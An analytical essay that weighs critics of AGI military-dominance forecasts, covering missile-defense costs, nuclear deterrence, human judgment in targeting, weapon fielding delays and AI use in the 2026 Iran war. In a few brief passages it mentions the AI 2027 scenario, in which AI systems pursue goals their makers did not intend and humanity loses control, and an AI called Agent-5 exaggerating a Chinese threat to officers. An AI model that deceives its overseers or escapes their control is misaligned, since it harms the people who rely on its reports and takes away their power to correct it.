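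The estimate depends on what counts as a "sufficient" lead, whose size Pimpale deliberately leaves open. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the project took two years, China would have AI as good as the model that started it for the last 17 months. If it took five years, China would have it for the last 53. The United States would have better AI by then, but China could have used its own capable AI to design decoys and quieter submarines. Pimpale expects leads to grow once AI helps develop its successors. Unless they do, a lead of months can't produce the result he describes, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's suggestion that months might be enough, at least where it relies on satellites and interceptors.

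The AI Frontiers article also makes an assumption about cost. Pimpale imagines a $1 million nuclear missile and a $10 million interceptor, which makes defense hopeless, and then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but the article predicts only about a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make the two weapons cost the same, and defense would again cost more than attack if each missile needed two interceptors or carried a convincing decoy.

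Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two small rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 percent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the non-production work for free, rockets would cost between a third and a half of what they do now. To cut the cost to a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the production cost, including welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale argues that much of the price of bought components also comes from office work. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. He may be right about such components, and mass production would lower prices further, but the company accounts alone don't support a tenfold saving.

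Pimpale's plan requires far more interceptors than the United States has. According to the longer essay, the country has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If misses are independent, a 99 percent chance of stopping one missile takes six interceptors, so 44 are enough for seven missiles. Pimpale calls for thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Most of those in space would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that stopping a single North Korean missile of a recent type would take more than 1,600 of them. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer modern Russian ones, which burn out faster. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not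 if the country under attack had time to launch most of its force.

Surprise therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to achieve with 100,000 weapons in orbit. Pimpale suggests that a country might disguise them as something harmless, such as a data center in space. A rival would still have years to wonder about so many satellites, and spies might discover what they were. Pimpale recognizes this tension and also considers an open build-up, in which the rival sees that it can't win and gives in. But the rival would then have just as many years to put its launchers on the road. Each version has a real advantage, and the estimate looks most plausible if one counts both advantages.

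### Nuclear weapons as a way to buy time

Another reply, the blog essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, accepts much of what Winter-Levy and Lalwani say about a first strike. Its author, who presents it as quick thoughts, doubts that any country could be certain enough to attack by surprise. To the author, missile defense looks too expensive on its own, although combining it with a first strike might work. The essay mainly argues that deterrence only gives a country time to build AI and better nuclear forces, and that a country that can't use this time will eventually lose.

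The author therefore assesses each rival of the United States separately. China would probably keep its deterrent, because it could use its own AI industry to invent countermeasures and to check the claims in foreign propaganda aimed at its leaders. Russia has a larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might decline as its economy became irrelevant, much as the Soviet Union did. Small nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on others, so they would be easier to disarm and pressure.

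On the way there, the leading country could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. It might build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, damage a rival's industry with deniable attacks, and use AI to persuade the rival's elites that resistance was pointless. Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that nobody can say beforehand which demand would be one too many.

The conclusion about China is a problem for both forecasts, which mainly describe a race between the United States and China. If a rival with good AI of its own can keep its deterrent, winning that race by a few months doesn't bring the dominance Aschenbrenner expects. His argument would apply better to countries that aren't in the race.

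The prediction about Russia is less convincing. The Soviet Union collapsed from within, over years, and nobody took away its weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, Fearon's main example. A poor nuclear power can evidently last a long time if its government is willing to let the country stay poor. An AI-driven economy might create a far larger gap, but the essay doesn't explain why that would bring down a nuclear-armed government when a thousandfold gap hasn't brought down North Korea's.

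### Whether defenders can keep up

Winter-Levy compares how fast a country turns progress in AI into a military advantage with how fast the countries it threatens adapt. Pimpale would accept that comparison and thinks the leader would be faster, since its AI could design an answer to each countermeasure more quickly and cheaply than the other side could invent the next one. Winter-Levy thinks defenders have the easier task because they only have to leave the attacker in doubt, which they can often do with nets, decoys and changed routines.

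The Soviet case suggests that he is too confident that governments will notice in time. Moscow had strong reasons to protect its submarines and still left them exposed for years. However, the attacker's projects are slow too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites an official estimate of three years for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and calls it generous. The first satellite of the radar constellation that Pimpale mentions is due to launch in 2028. Any government can watch these systems being built, and most of the cheap countermeasures would take less time than the satellites.

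Defenders would have the least warning of an improvement in software, because it could come within weeks and without any construction, and would work on data the attacker already had. It would threaten mobile launchers before submarines, because satellites already photograph the places where launchers hide, while there may be no recording of a submarine for an AI to analyze. Russia and China would be more exposed than the United States, which has no mobile launchers. If they waited for evidence of the improvement before moving their launchers more often or building decoys, they would probably be too late.

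## Jon Lindsay on human judgment in war and exaggerated threats

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly ask what AI could do to another country's weapons, while Jon Lindsay is more interested in the people who would have to tell the AI what to do. Lindsay teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech and is a former US Navy intelligence officer. Perry World House published his essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* in November 2025.

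Lindsay quotes Aschenbrenner's claims that AGI will bring an overwhelming military advantage and could overthrow the US government. He also quotes the questions that defense officials in AI 2027 ask about nuclear deterrence and a six-month lead. He then argues that stories about AGI are self-contradictory and so can support any conclusion, that many of the people who spread them profit from them, and that machines cannot supply the judgment that directs a war. The essay is short and polemical, and he admits that it can't do justice to the deeper questions. He developed the argument about judgment more fully in earlier publications, several of them with the economist Avi Goldfarb.

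### Whether the stories contradict themselves

Lindsay borrows the "principle of explosion" from logic. If someone accepts both P and not-P, then "P or Q" is true because P is, whatever Q is. But not-P rules out P, so Q must be true. Q could be that America will dominate the world, that China will, or that the moon is made of cheese. Lindsay calls this a fallacy, but the inference is valid in classical logic. The mistake is accepting both premises, so his argument depends on there being a real contradiction.

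Lindsay takes his examples from a posthumous book on AI by Henry Kissinger and several co-authors, not from the two forecasts. The book predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. Both can be true, because a missile can hit its target exactly even if the report that identified the target was wrong. The book also predicts that humanity will either lose control of a race or fall under a single victor, but these are alternatives, like the two endings of AI 2027.

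His complaint is stronger when read as one about vagueness. He points out that definitions of AGI range from human-level ability to a new form of superhuman life, so a writer can cite evidence for the first and draw alarming conclusions about the second. Fearon made a similar complaint about Calvinball. The charge of vagueness doesn't fit AI 2027 very well, though, because its prediction of a million robots a month by late 2028 is specific enough to be proved wrong.

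The two claims Lindsay quotes from Aschenbrenner are in tension. A government can hardly count on a system for an advantage over China if the same system could overthrow that government. Aschenbrenner avoids a contradiction by assuming that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time, so his military forecast holds only if they do. In the race ending of AI 2027, developers fail to control it, and neither government gets the advantage it sought.

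### Who gains from an inflated threat

Lindsay's argument about motives is easier to support. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Almost any sum would look reasonable if AGI could solve every other scientific problem. He adds that the safety rules AI companies ask for could also keep out smaller competitors, and that defense contractors and procurement offices benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. Scholars call exaggerating threats in this way securitization.

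In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay explains why the exaggeration can last. A few contractors and officials gain a lot from each program, while the costs are spread over everyone else, and most policymakers can't evaluate the technical claims. His best example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on its software. People had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research.

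Parnas, however, made technical objections that would have been good even if nobody had stood to gain from the program. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and that the enemy could change either on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system realistically before a war. Military software usually becomes reliable only after people repair it in the field. He noted that the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, but a missile war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for such repairs.

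A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, but not less likely to be true. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and an AI company then announces that it is true. If the company had a 90 percent chance of announcing this whether or not it was true, the reader's estimate should stay at 20 percent. If that chance was 90 percent for a true claim and 60 percent for a false one, the estimate should rise to about 27 percent. It is sensible to give the announcement little weight and examine the evidence behind it.

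Aschenbrenner's investment fund gives him a reason to want his forecast believed, but he may have started the fund because he believed the forecast. AI 2027 would be an odd advertisement for the industry, since in one ending the leading company's product leads to human extinction. Lindsay replies that frightening forecasts sell AI as well as hopeful ones do. If so, every forecast of powerful AI would be suspect, whether hopeful or frightening. Lindsay also says that extrapolations like those in AI 2027 rest on dubious assumptions, but he does not identify them, which weakens the objection.

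Goldfarb's conclusions are also hard to predict from his interests. He discloses that he works for a nonprofit that helps start-ups, some of which hope to sell to the defense industry, yet he argues that AI will be less useful in war than enthusiasts expect.

### From observing to acting

Military writers often describe a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA loop. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, match these steps to the four parts of a decision in economics: data, prediction, judgment and action. The search for a mobile missile launcher can illustrate them:

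1. **Observe (data).** A satellite photographs a large truck under some trees. Digital sensors have automated much of this work.
2. **Orient (prediction).** Someone has to work out what the truck is. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, which includes recognizing images and translating texts. This is the step that AI is now making cheaper.
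3. **Decide (judgment).** Someone has to settle how much destroying a launcher is worth, and how bad it would be to hit a truck full of refugees.
4. **Act (action).** A missile flies to the target. Machines took over much of this step in the industrial age.

Suppose an AI estimates a 90 percent chance that the truck is a launcher. A strike then makes sense only if hitting the wrong truck would be less than nine times as bad as hitting a launcher would be good, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. Given the same estimate, a general defending the country against invasion and one policing a ceasefire could reasonably make opposite choices. A better model might raise the estimate to 99 percent and the limit to 99 times, but somebody would still have to judge how bad the mistake would be. Lindsay gives an everyday example. People can't decide whether to take an umbrella from a weather forecast alone,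 because the choice also depends on how much they mind getting wet.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgment to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Earlier automation had a similar effect. Guided weapons let armies do more with smaller forces, but armies needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to direct them. With more predictions to act on, even junior soldiers may have to judge whether the data are reliable and whether a strike makes political sense.

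How far machines can replace people depends on the data and on how clearly people can state their goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish four cases.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

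Jon Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb think commanders in war mostly face poor data and difficult judgments. In their later article *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they therefore expect wars fought with AI to involve much uncertainty, friction and controversy. An enemy would also try to add to these problems, for example by planting false data, inventing tactics that no model had seen in training, or forcing its opponent to choose among more controversial targets.

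In his 2023 article, Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that favor machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017. He finds that war easily meets only one, a tolerance for error, and even that doesn't hold for nuclear operations. Some of the other conditions reflect what machines could not do in 2017, such as follow long chains of reasoning, and objections based on them have weakened as models have improved. But better software wouldn't stop wars from changing quickly, differing from one another, and dividing the people fighting them over their aims.

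### Gaining an advantage while people set the goals

The strongest reply to Lindsay is that a country could gain an enormous advantage while people still made every important judgment. For example, a president who orders a system to find every enemy submarine has already supplied most of the judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves say that if people can specify a judgment in advance, they can apply it to many cases, and they think this would give leaders a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) reach a related result with a formal model in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*. They find that in complex situations, whether better prediction makes judgment more important depends a great deal on whether better prediction allows automated decisions.

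Aschenbrenner's military argument doesn't require machines to choose the goals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and that rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. People have long pursued both aims. The tank sights and guided bombs of the Gulf War had no judgment, but they still helped the coalition win a very lopsided victory.

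His route from AGI to dominance also depends largely on work in laboratories and factories. Lindsay expects AI to be most useful in the parts of war that most resemble peace, and weapons research resembles peace fairly closely. Engineers can agree on what an interceptor should do, test it many times and measure the results. The argument about judgment therefore applies much less to inventing weapons than to fighting with them. It is strongest against a disarming first strike or a missile shield, which would have to work the first time against an enemy whose response nobody had seen. Lindsay's use of Parnas supports Fearon on that point.

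Lindsay accepts that very unequal wars have happened, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico and the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British-led army with machine guns destroyed a much larger Sudanese force. He calls such cases rare, because armies try hard not to repeat them, and hardly anyone would fight with spears in an economy that could make machine guns. This is a good answer when rivals modernize together, but Aschenbrenner predicts that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap between their economies before the slower one could adapt. To rebut that, Lindsay would need to address how quickly the gap would grow, which his argument about judgment doesn't do.

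### Bargaining with a stronger country

In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), a paper for a conference on the economics of AI, Lindsay assumes for the sake of argument that AI increases military power and asks how this would affect bargaining between rivals. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. The first country expects 40 from a war (50 minus 10), so it would accept any share of at least 40. The second would concede up to 60 to avoid a war. If AI raises the first country's chance of winning to 80 percent, and both sides know it, the range of acceptable deals moves to between 70 and 90. The first country gains about 30 units without a war.

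But many uses of military AI depend on secrecy. If the second country doesn't know that the balance has changed, it will still offer at most 60, while the first now demands at least 70, so they may go to war. The first country could reveal what its AI can do, but that would help its rival prepare countermeasures. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a clear American lead would persuade China to accept terms, because China would have to believe in the lead without learning enough to counter it.

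Lindsay also argues that a country fighting with robots shows that it can kill, but not that it is willing to suffer. An opponent that doubts the country's resolve may prolong the war or attack civilians. He cites evidence that militants subjected to drone strikes tended to carry out more attacks on civilians.

Lindsay concludes that AI's effect on national security is indeterminate and that simple scenarios of military dominance can probably be discounted. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. In the example, AI could make war more or less likely, but the first country is better off in both cases because it gets a better deal or a better chance of winning.

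### People and software in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, offers some evidence of how people and AI divide the work of fighting a war. In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished, Lindsay writes that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven system identified possible targets, and Anthropic's Claude helped planners sort and rank them. He argues that people still made the decisions and that the campaign drew on decades of trial and error. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a Lawfare podcast that AI targeting takes decades and billions of dollars to build. Both emphasize organizations over machines, but this also implies that a country with the right organization could keep its advantage for a long time.

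The United States went on to strike more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But the defense analyst John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that the air campaign failed. If he is right, the war fits Lindsay's view that better tactics don't guarantee a better strategy. The war is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the AI mainly helped choose targets for weapons that already existed.

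The war also casts doubt on how much judgment the people exercised. Arquilla calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each received less than three minutes of attention. This assumes that people considered targets one at a time; ten teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Even so, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed 150 to 175 people, depending on the count, most of them children. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Arquilla says the targeting data predated the school and that nobody checked them against recent satellite images.

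Prediction and judgment are harder to separate in practice than in the OODA loop. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgment deeper into the system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating 2026) retells a 1983 case that shows how closely the two can be connected. When a computer warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov of an American missile launch, he correctly believed the warning was false, so he decided not to alert his superiors. His prediction was better than the computer's, and a future AI might make the same one. But he also used judgment when he chose to act on his belief, knowing what would happen if he was wrong.

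### Approximately zero

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, a much stricter definition than Aschenbrenner's. A system that designed missiles better than any engineer but was a poor judge of character would not qualify. So the military events in either forecast could happen even if Lindsay is right about AGI as he defines it.

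His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this still applies to language models because they can't make real moral or institutional commitments. His estimate follows from his view of judgment, so it adds no independent support for that view. His military argument doesn't depend on the estimate, since it would also apply to an AI that outperformed people at nearly everything but still worked toward goals people set.

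He is surer about this than the evidence allows. The uneven abilities of AI models in late 2026 are a reason to doubt that his kind of AGI will appear in 2027, but they are very weak evidence about 2041. He and Goldfarb seem to have been less certain in their 2022 article. In a passage that the website OODA Loop reproduces, they leave open whether some components of judgment could be automated.

A machine can also be dangerous without caring about anything. A heat-seeking missile pursues an aircraft without caring whether it hits. The race ending of AI 2027 requires AI systems that steadily pursue goals their makers did not intend, and Haugeland's remark doesn't rule out such systems.

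### The risks Lindsay considers more pressing

Lindsay worries more about the politics of 2027 than about AGI. He mentions a polarized American election season, China's military preparations over Taiwan and a smoldering nuclear crisis over Ukraine. He also thinks that AI investment is probably a bubble and that a crash could do more damage to global security than an intelligence explosion.

Lindsay expects military leaders to trust automated systems too much, miscalculate as a result, and unintentionally enter long wars that they then fail to win with AI. Organizations may become bafflingly complex as they adapt to AI, and governments may spend money on software that they should have spent on people. Officers who use AI for their reading and writing may lose the ability to think a problem through.

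Lindsay mentions each of these risks only briefly, but some are easier to study than AGI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how West Point cadets and the general public identified military targets in a hypothetical task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use AI appropriately, although the researchers could not prove this. The result modestly supports Lindsay's advice to invest in people as well as machines.

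Lindsay thinks Israel's loose rules of engagement probably did more to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza than deference to its Lavender targeting system did, since Israel would have used a more accurate system under the same rules.

Several of these dangers would grow if the forecasts were right about AI's abilities. Users would have more reason to trust a better system and would get less practice working without it. Officers who had stopped thinking problems through themselves would also find it harder to notice that an AI like Agent-5 was exaggerating a Chinese threat.

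## Paul Scharre on the delay between invention and fielded weapons

After someone invents a weapon, an armed force still has to test it, pay for it, have it made in large numbers, train people to use it and change its tactics. Paul Scharre thinks this takes so long that a one-year lead in AI may make no difference in war. He fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, according to its *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025).

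Scharre also wrote "The AGI Moment", a chapter in Hal Brands's 2026 volume *Geopolitics of AI*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites that chapter, together with Fearon's, for the objection that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Scharre explained his reasons in an 80,000 Hours interview with host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. When he discusses AGI there, he names neither forecast, but he criticizes a step in both of their arguments. He says he often reads accounts in which AI reaches human level and then "magic happens": it improves itself within hours or months, builds robot factories and takes over the world. He asks how it would do this, given the physical constraints.

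### A transformation that takes decades

Scharre takes AI itself seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that it is "kind of bonkers" to doubt that AGI could transform society within a few decades. He said that developments he had expected around 2040 were already happening, and that even the ten years some critics predict for AGI is very soon.

He also expects AI to transform war. He thinks fighting may eventually become too fast for people to direct, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". But he puts this 30 or 40 years away. Over the first five to ten years he expects more drones with slightly more autonomy, better image recognition, and a good deal of office automation. The US Army, for example, takes hours to turn a satellite picture into targeting data for its artillery, and automation might cut that to minutes. He expects small swarms of cooperating drones after 15 to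 20 years. His one exception is cyberwarfare, where he thinks people will have to hand control to machines much sooner.

Scharre notes that missiles need perhaps 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles would last hours, and even a lightning invasion would take days. Aschenbrenner could accept these limits, since a country can still lose a war that takes hours or days. The decades of preparation are the main challenge to the forecasts.

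Those decades are hard to reconcile with what Scharre says about AGI. If AGI could arrive within about ten years, most of his timeline would come after it, and armed forces would have AGI to help them reorganize. He doesn't say how much faster they would then reorganize. He seems to be extending the pace at which armies have adopted earlier inventions, but his disagreement with the forecasters is about whether that pace would continue after AGI.

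### Pilots on the ground

Scharre considers adoption a bigger barrier than technology. Commanders first have to imagine a different way of fighting. New companies then have to get past procurement rules that favor existing suppliers. After that, soldiers have to work out what the new equipment is good for. He compares this to a chief executive buying every employee a chatbot subscription, which changes very little until people have experimented with it. In earlier military revolutions, he says, finding the best way to use tanks or aircraft mattered more than having them first.

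Scharre's best example is drones. The US Air Force and Army fly nearly the same aircraft, built by the same company. Air Force officers value being pilots, so their drone crews sit in a sort of cockpit on the ground, wearing flight suits. The Army doesn't care about pilots and lets enlisted soldiers fly its drones. It adopted automatic takeoff and landing earlier and is more open to having one person control several aircraft. But the Army cares deeply about going to war in person, so it sent its operators to Iraq and Afghanistan although they could have worked from the United States.

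The aircraft were so similar that the technology can't explain the difference, and a better drone would have met the same resistance. But the example also shows that the delay depends heavily on who is adopting the weapon, and that fear can shorten it. Scharre says battlefield results ultimately decide what armies adopt. Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front by 2025, and it used explosive drone boats worth a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. A government that believed it was about to lose an AI race might behave more like Ukraine than like the peacetime Air Force.

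There was little sign of such urgency in Washington when he gave the interview. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI received about 1 percent of American defense spending, and said the Joint Strike Fighter was the Pentagon's real priority.

### Fearon's thousands of small decisions

Fearon reaches a similar view from theory. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he imagines that AGI finds a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. Turning the idea into factories and production processes would still take a thousand small policy decisions, and making the drones useful to an army would take thousands more. The people who make these decisions want different things, and each knows something the others don't.

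He compares the difficulty to the speed of light, saying there are also hard limits on how well any group can combine what its members know and want. He cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more options by vote can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. The theorem therefore doesn't restrict a commander whose orders everyone obeys, and an army is much closer to that than a legislature is. It also doesn't address how long a decision takes.

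The point about private information is stronger, because a commander can't order people to be honest. A contractor may exaggerate how ready a factory is, and a unit may hide the failures of a drone its general likes. Scharre cites VRYAN, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports. A superintelligence might be better at catching such reports, but it would need an independent way to check them.

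Fearon suspects that AGI's most important military effect may be on the defense industrial base, the companies and factories that make weapons. The country that gains most may be the one that works out how to make this industry radically more efficient. His view is surprisingly close to that of Aschenbrenner, who also expects factories to multiply the leader's power. Fearon thinks the obstacles are mainly political, because some companies, workers and regions would lose contracts if the industry became more efficient. Even if AI could design better factories, a government would have to be willing and able to close the existing ones.

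If a government managed this, every later weapon would reach the troops sooner, and AI would have shortened the fielding delay that Fearon and Scharre describe.

### One drone from design to battlefield

Suppose an AI designs a small drone that flies in swarms of 100 and attacks enemy radars without an operator. The months in the table are invented for illustration, and each stage starts only when the previous one ends. The third column assumes that AI helps wherever it can but the government keeps its usual rules.

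| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI | What mostly limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1 | Computing power |
| Testing | 12 | 8 | Physical flights |
| Procurement | 24 | 20 | Institutions |
| Production | 18 | 12 | Materials and machinery |
| Training | 12 | 4 | People and exercises |
| Doctrine (how to fight with it) | 18 | 12 | Institutions and experiments |
| **Total** | **96** | **57** | |

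AI helps most with design, but design takes only one of the original eight years, so an AI that designed the drone instantly and sped up nothing else would still leave a seven-year delay.

Some testing goes faster with more drones. To be 95 percent sure that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 100, testers need about 300 flights without a failure. Thirty drones could complete those flights in a few days by flying ten times each. A swarm of 100 drones is harder to test because they all have to fly together to count as one test, so 300 tests would take 30,000 flights. Simulations could replace many of those flights if someone had first checked the simulations against real flights.

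However, no test range can show what a real enemy will do. Scharre thinks a country already at war could collect good data on this, as Ukraine can. He expects systems developed in peacetime to do worse in war than they did in tests.

AI could write the procurement documents in an afternoon, but Congress would still have to approve the money, and officers whose programs might lose funding would still object. A frightened government could shorten this stage more than any other, because almost nothing physical happens in it. If emergency powers cut procurement to two months, the total would fall from 57 months to 39.

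Drone production depends on motors, batteries, chips and machine tools. A factory that makes 100 drones a day needs 100 days to make 10,000, but getting the factory to that rate may take much longer. AI could find faults on the production line or redesign the drone to avoid a scarce part. It could do much less about a shortage of something every design needs.

Autonomy would greatly reduce the need for training. Scharre notes that 10,000 remotely controlled drones need about 10,000 people to fly them. If one person could launch 100 at a time, the army would need only 100 people, and the skill would be in software that costs almost nothing to copy. The army would still have to train mechanics and practice moving the drones to the front.

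Finally, commanders have to decide which units get the drones, who may launch a swarm, and how to keep it away from friendly radars. AI could suggest answers and run war games, but the units would have to try out those answers, and some officers would have to give up a way of fighting they had spent their careers learning.

Even 39 months is far longer than the year or less that AI 2027 allows for fielding new classes of weapon in its race ending. To field a weapon in about a year, the army would have to run nearly all the stages at once, which it can do if it accepts weapons it hasn't finished testing. Scharre worries that China's armed forces may do this because they feel behind. They might deploy a drone with a high failure rate because Xi Jinping had ordered it.

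### The forecasters' answer

AI 2027 partly accounts for this objection. In its scenario, the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI until governments waive the usual rules and superintelligences manage the factories. In the drone example, waivers would shorten procurement and better management would shorten production, which are two of the longest stages.

AI 2027 also has a possible answer on training and doctrine. A robot army under AI command would have far fewer people like Scharre's pilots and Fearon's quarreling officials, and new tactics could reach every robot as a software update. But to get this speed, a government would have to hand command to AI, and in the race ending, humanity loses control by trusting AI with that much power. Keeping people in charge for safety would also keep much of the delay.

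The scenario seems weakest on testing, because Parnas's objection to missile defense still applies. He argued that even with good management, engineers can't know what the enemy's missiles will do.

### What happens to a lead

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories might be 6 to 12 months. He estimated that the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in adopting AI. He concluded that the laboratories' advantage "means nothing" and that the real contest is over adoption.

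This conclusion doesn't follow from slow fielding alone. Suppose an American laboratory invents a weapon one year before a Chinese laboratory does, and both countries' forces take five years to field it. American forces will still have the weapon a year earlier, so the delay postpones their advantage without reducing it. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence, that one year would be worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

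Scharre's argument works if the two countries' delays differ. If the United States took five years to field a weapon after inventing it and China took three, China would field the weapon a year earlier despite inventing it a year later. He doesn't claim to know which country would be faster. A long delay also gives the country that is behind more time to steal the design, copy it or prepare a defense.

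Others have made similar arguments. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks that they are easy to overstate and that being first would help less than people expect. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that the US military needs tested, certified models built into working systems more than it needs the best model. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only three months behind the best. If so, rivals would have a model as good as today's best long before an army could field a system built on today's best model.

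The contributors to Brands's volume also disagree with each other about this. Alnajar notes in a review that Brands considers American advantage "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era", while Mark Leonard, another contributor, expects AI to become a commodity that gives nobody a first-mover advantage.

All of them could be wrong about an intelligence explosion. Three months is a short time at the 2026 pace of model improvement, but it might be a very long time if AI systems were doing the research. A company with such systems would also have good reason not to publish them.

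### Software and cyberattacks

Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months might be enough relies partly on hacking, to which the objection about fielding delays mostly doesn't apply. Attackers don't need a factory to produce a cyberattack, and they can copy it for free. Scharre says Russian attacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

In cyberwar, the fielding delay can even help the attacker. Scharre points out that many break-ins use flaws that already have a patch, because people haven't installed it. Suppose AI finds a flaw and writes a patch within a day. If the attacker acts within a week and the defender takes three months to update every computer, the attacker has nearly three months to use the flaw. Defenders may also hesitate to let a powerful AI act freely on their own networks, since it might lock out the staff, while an attacker can accept more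 risk.

AI could also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, or by writing software with fewer of them. Scharre has heard good arguments on both sides and doesn't predict which will prevail. Ukraine kept fighting after the attacks he describes, so speed in cyberspace does not by itself win a war. A much stronger AI might do far more damage, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires it to shut down an entire military.

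Better software can also improve weapons that an army already owns. A program that turned existing drones into a swarm would skip most of the production stage, but it would still need testing, and soldiers would still have to learn when to trust it. This looks like the most plausible route to a quick military advantage on the ground, and the Iran war provides some evidence about it.

### Maven in the Iran war

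The war began four months after Scharre's interview. As Lindsay described, Maven and Claude helped American planners choose 1,000 targets for the first day.

Maven's history supports Scharre's point about delay. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to search drone video, and it took nearly nine years to become part of a campaign on this scale. But Claude, a kind of AI that was new to the public when Anthropic released the first version in 2023, was helping to plan a war within three years. That is considerably shorter than the lag of five to ten years that Scharre gave for the military as a whole.

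The two figures are compatible. The slow part was building a system that connected sensors, analysts and weapons, and persuading people to use it. Once that was done, adding a better model took much less time. If this holds more generally, militaries will take a long time to field the first version of an AI system but only a short time to field later ones. Scharre's average will then look increasingly too long for tasks like targeting, though it would still be reasonable for new kinds of weapon.

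The war provides much less evidence about decisive advantage, not least because Iran had no nuclear weapons. In June, Scharre (2026) called the conflict America's first taste of an era in which cheap drones and AI help weaker countries and armed groups. He argues that the United States used to have long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons but won't have one in drones or AI. Aschenbrenner credits stealth and precision-guided weapons for the victory over Iraq in 1991. If Scharre is right, the United States could speed up its adoption of drones and AI and still see its advantage shrink, because its opponents are adopting them too.

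### Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried to field drones quickly. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The deadline passed in August 2025, and press accounts put the number delivered in the hundreds. The Pentagon published few figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from production and how much from contracts or software.

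This counts against the expectation of thousands of new weapons within a year, because Replicator had support from the top of the department and used mostly existing designs. But it is poor evidence about what drones in general require, since Ukraine was using them in far larger numbers during the same period. It also came before AI could do much of the engineering. Replicator shows that the United States was slow in peacetime, but it doesn't establish how fast a government would move with superintelligent help, or whether the drones would have been decisive if they had arrived on time.

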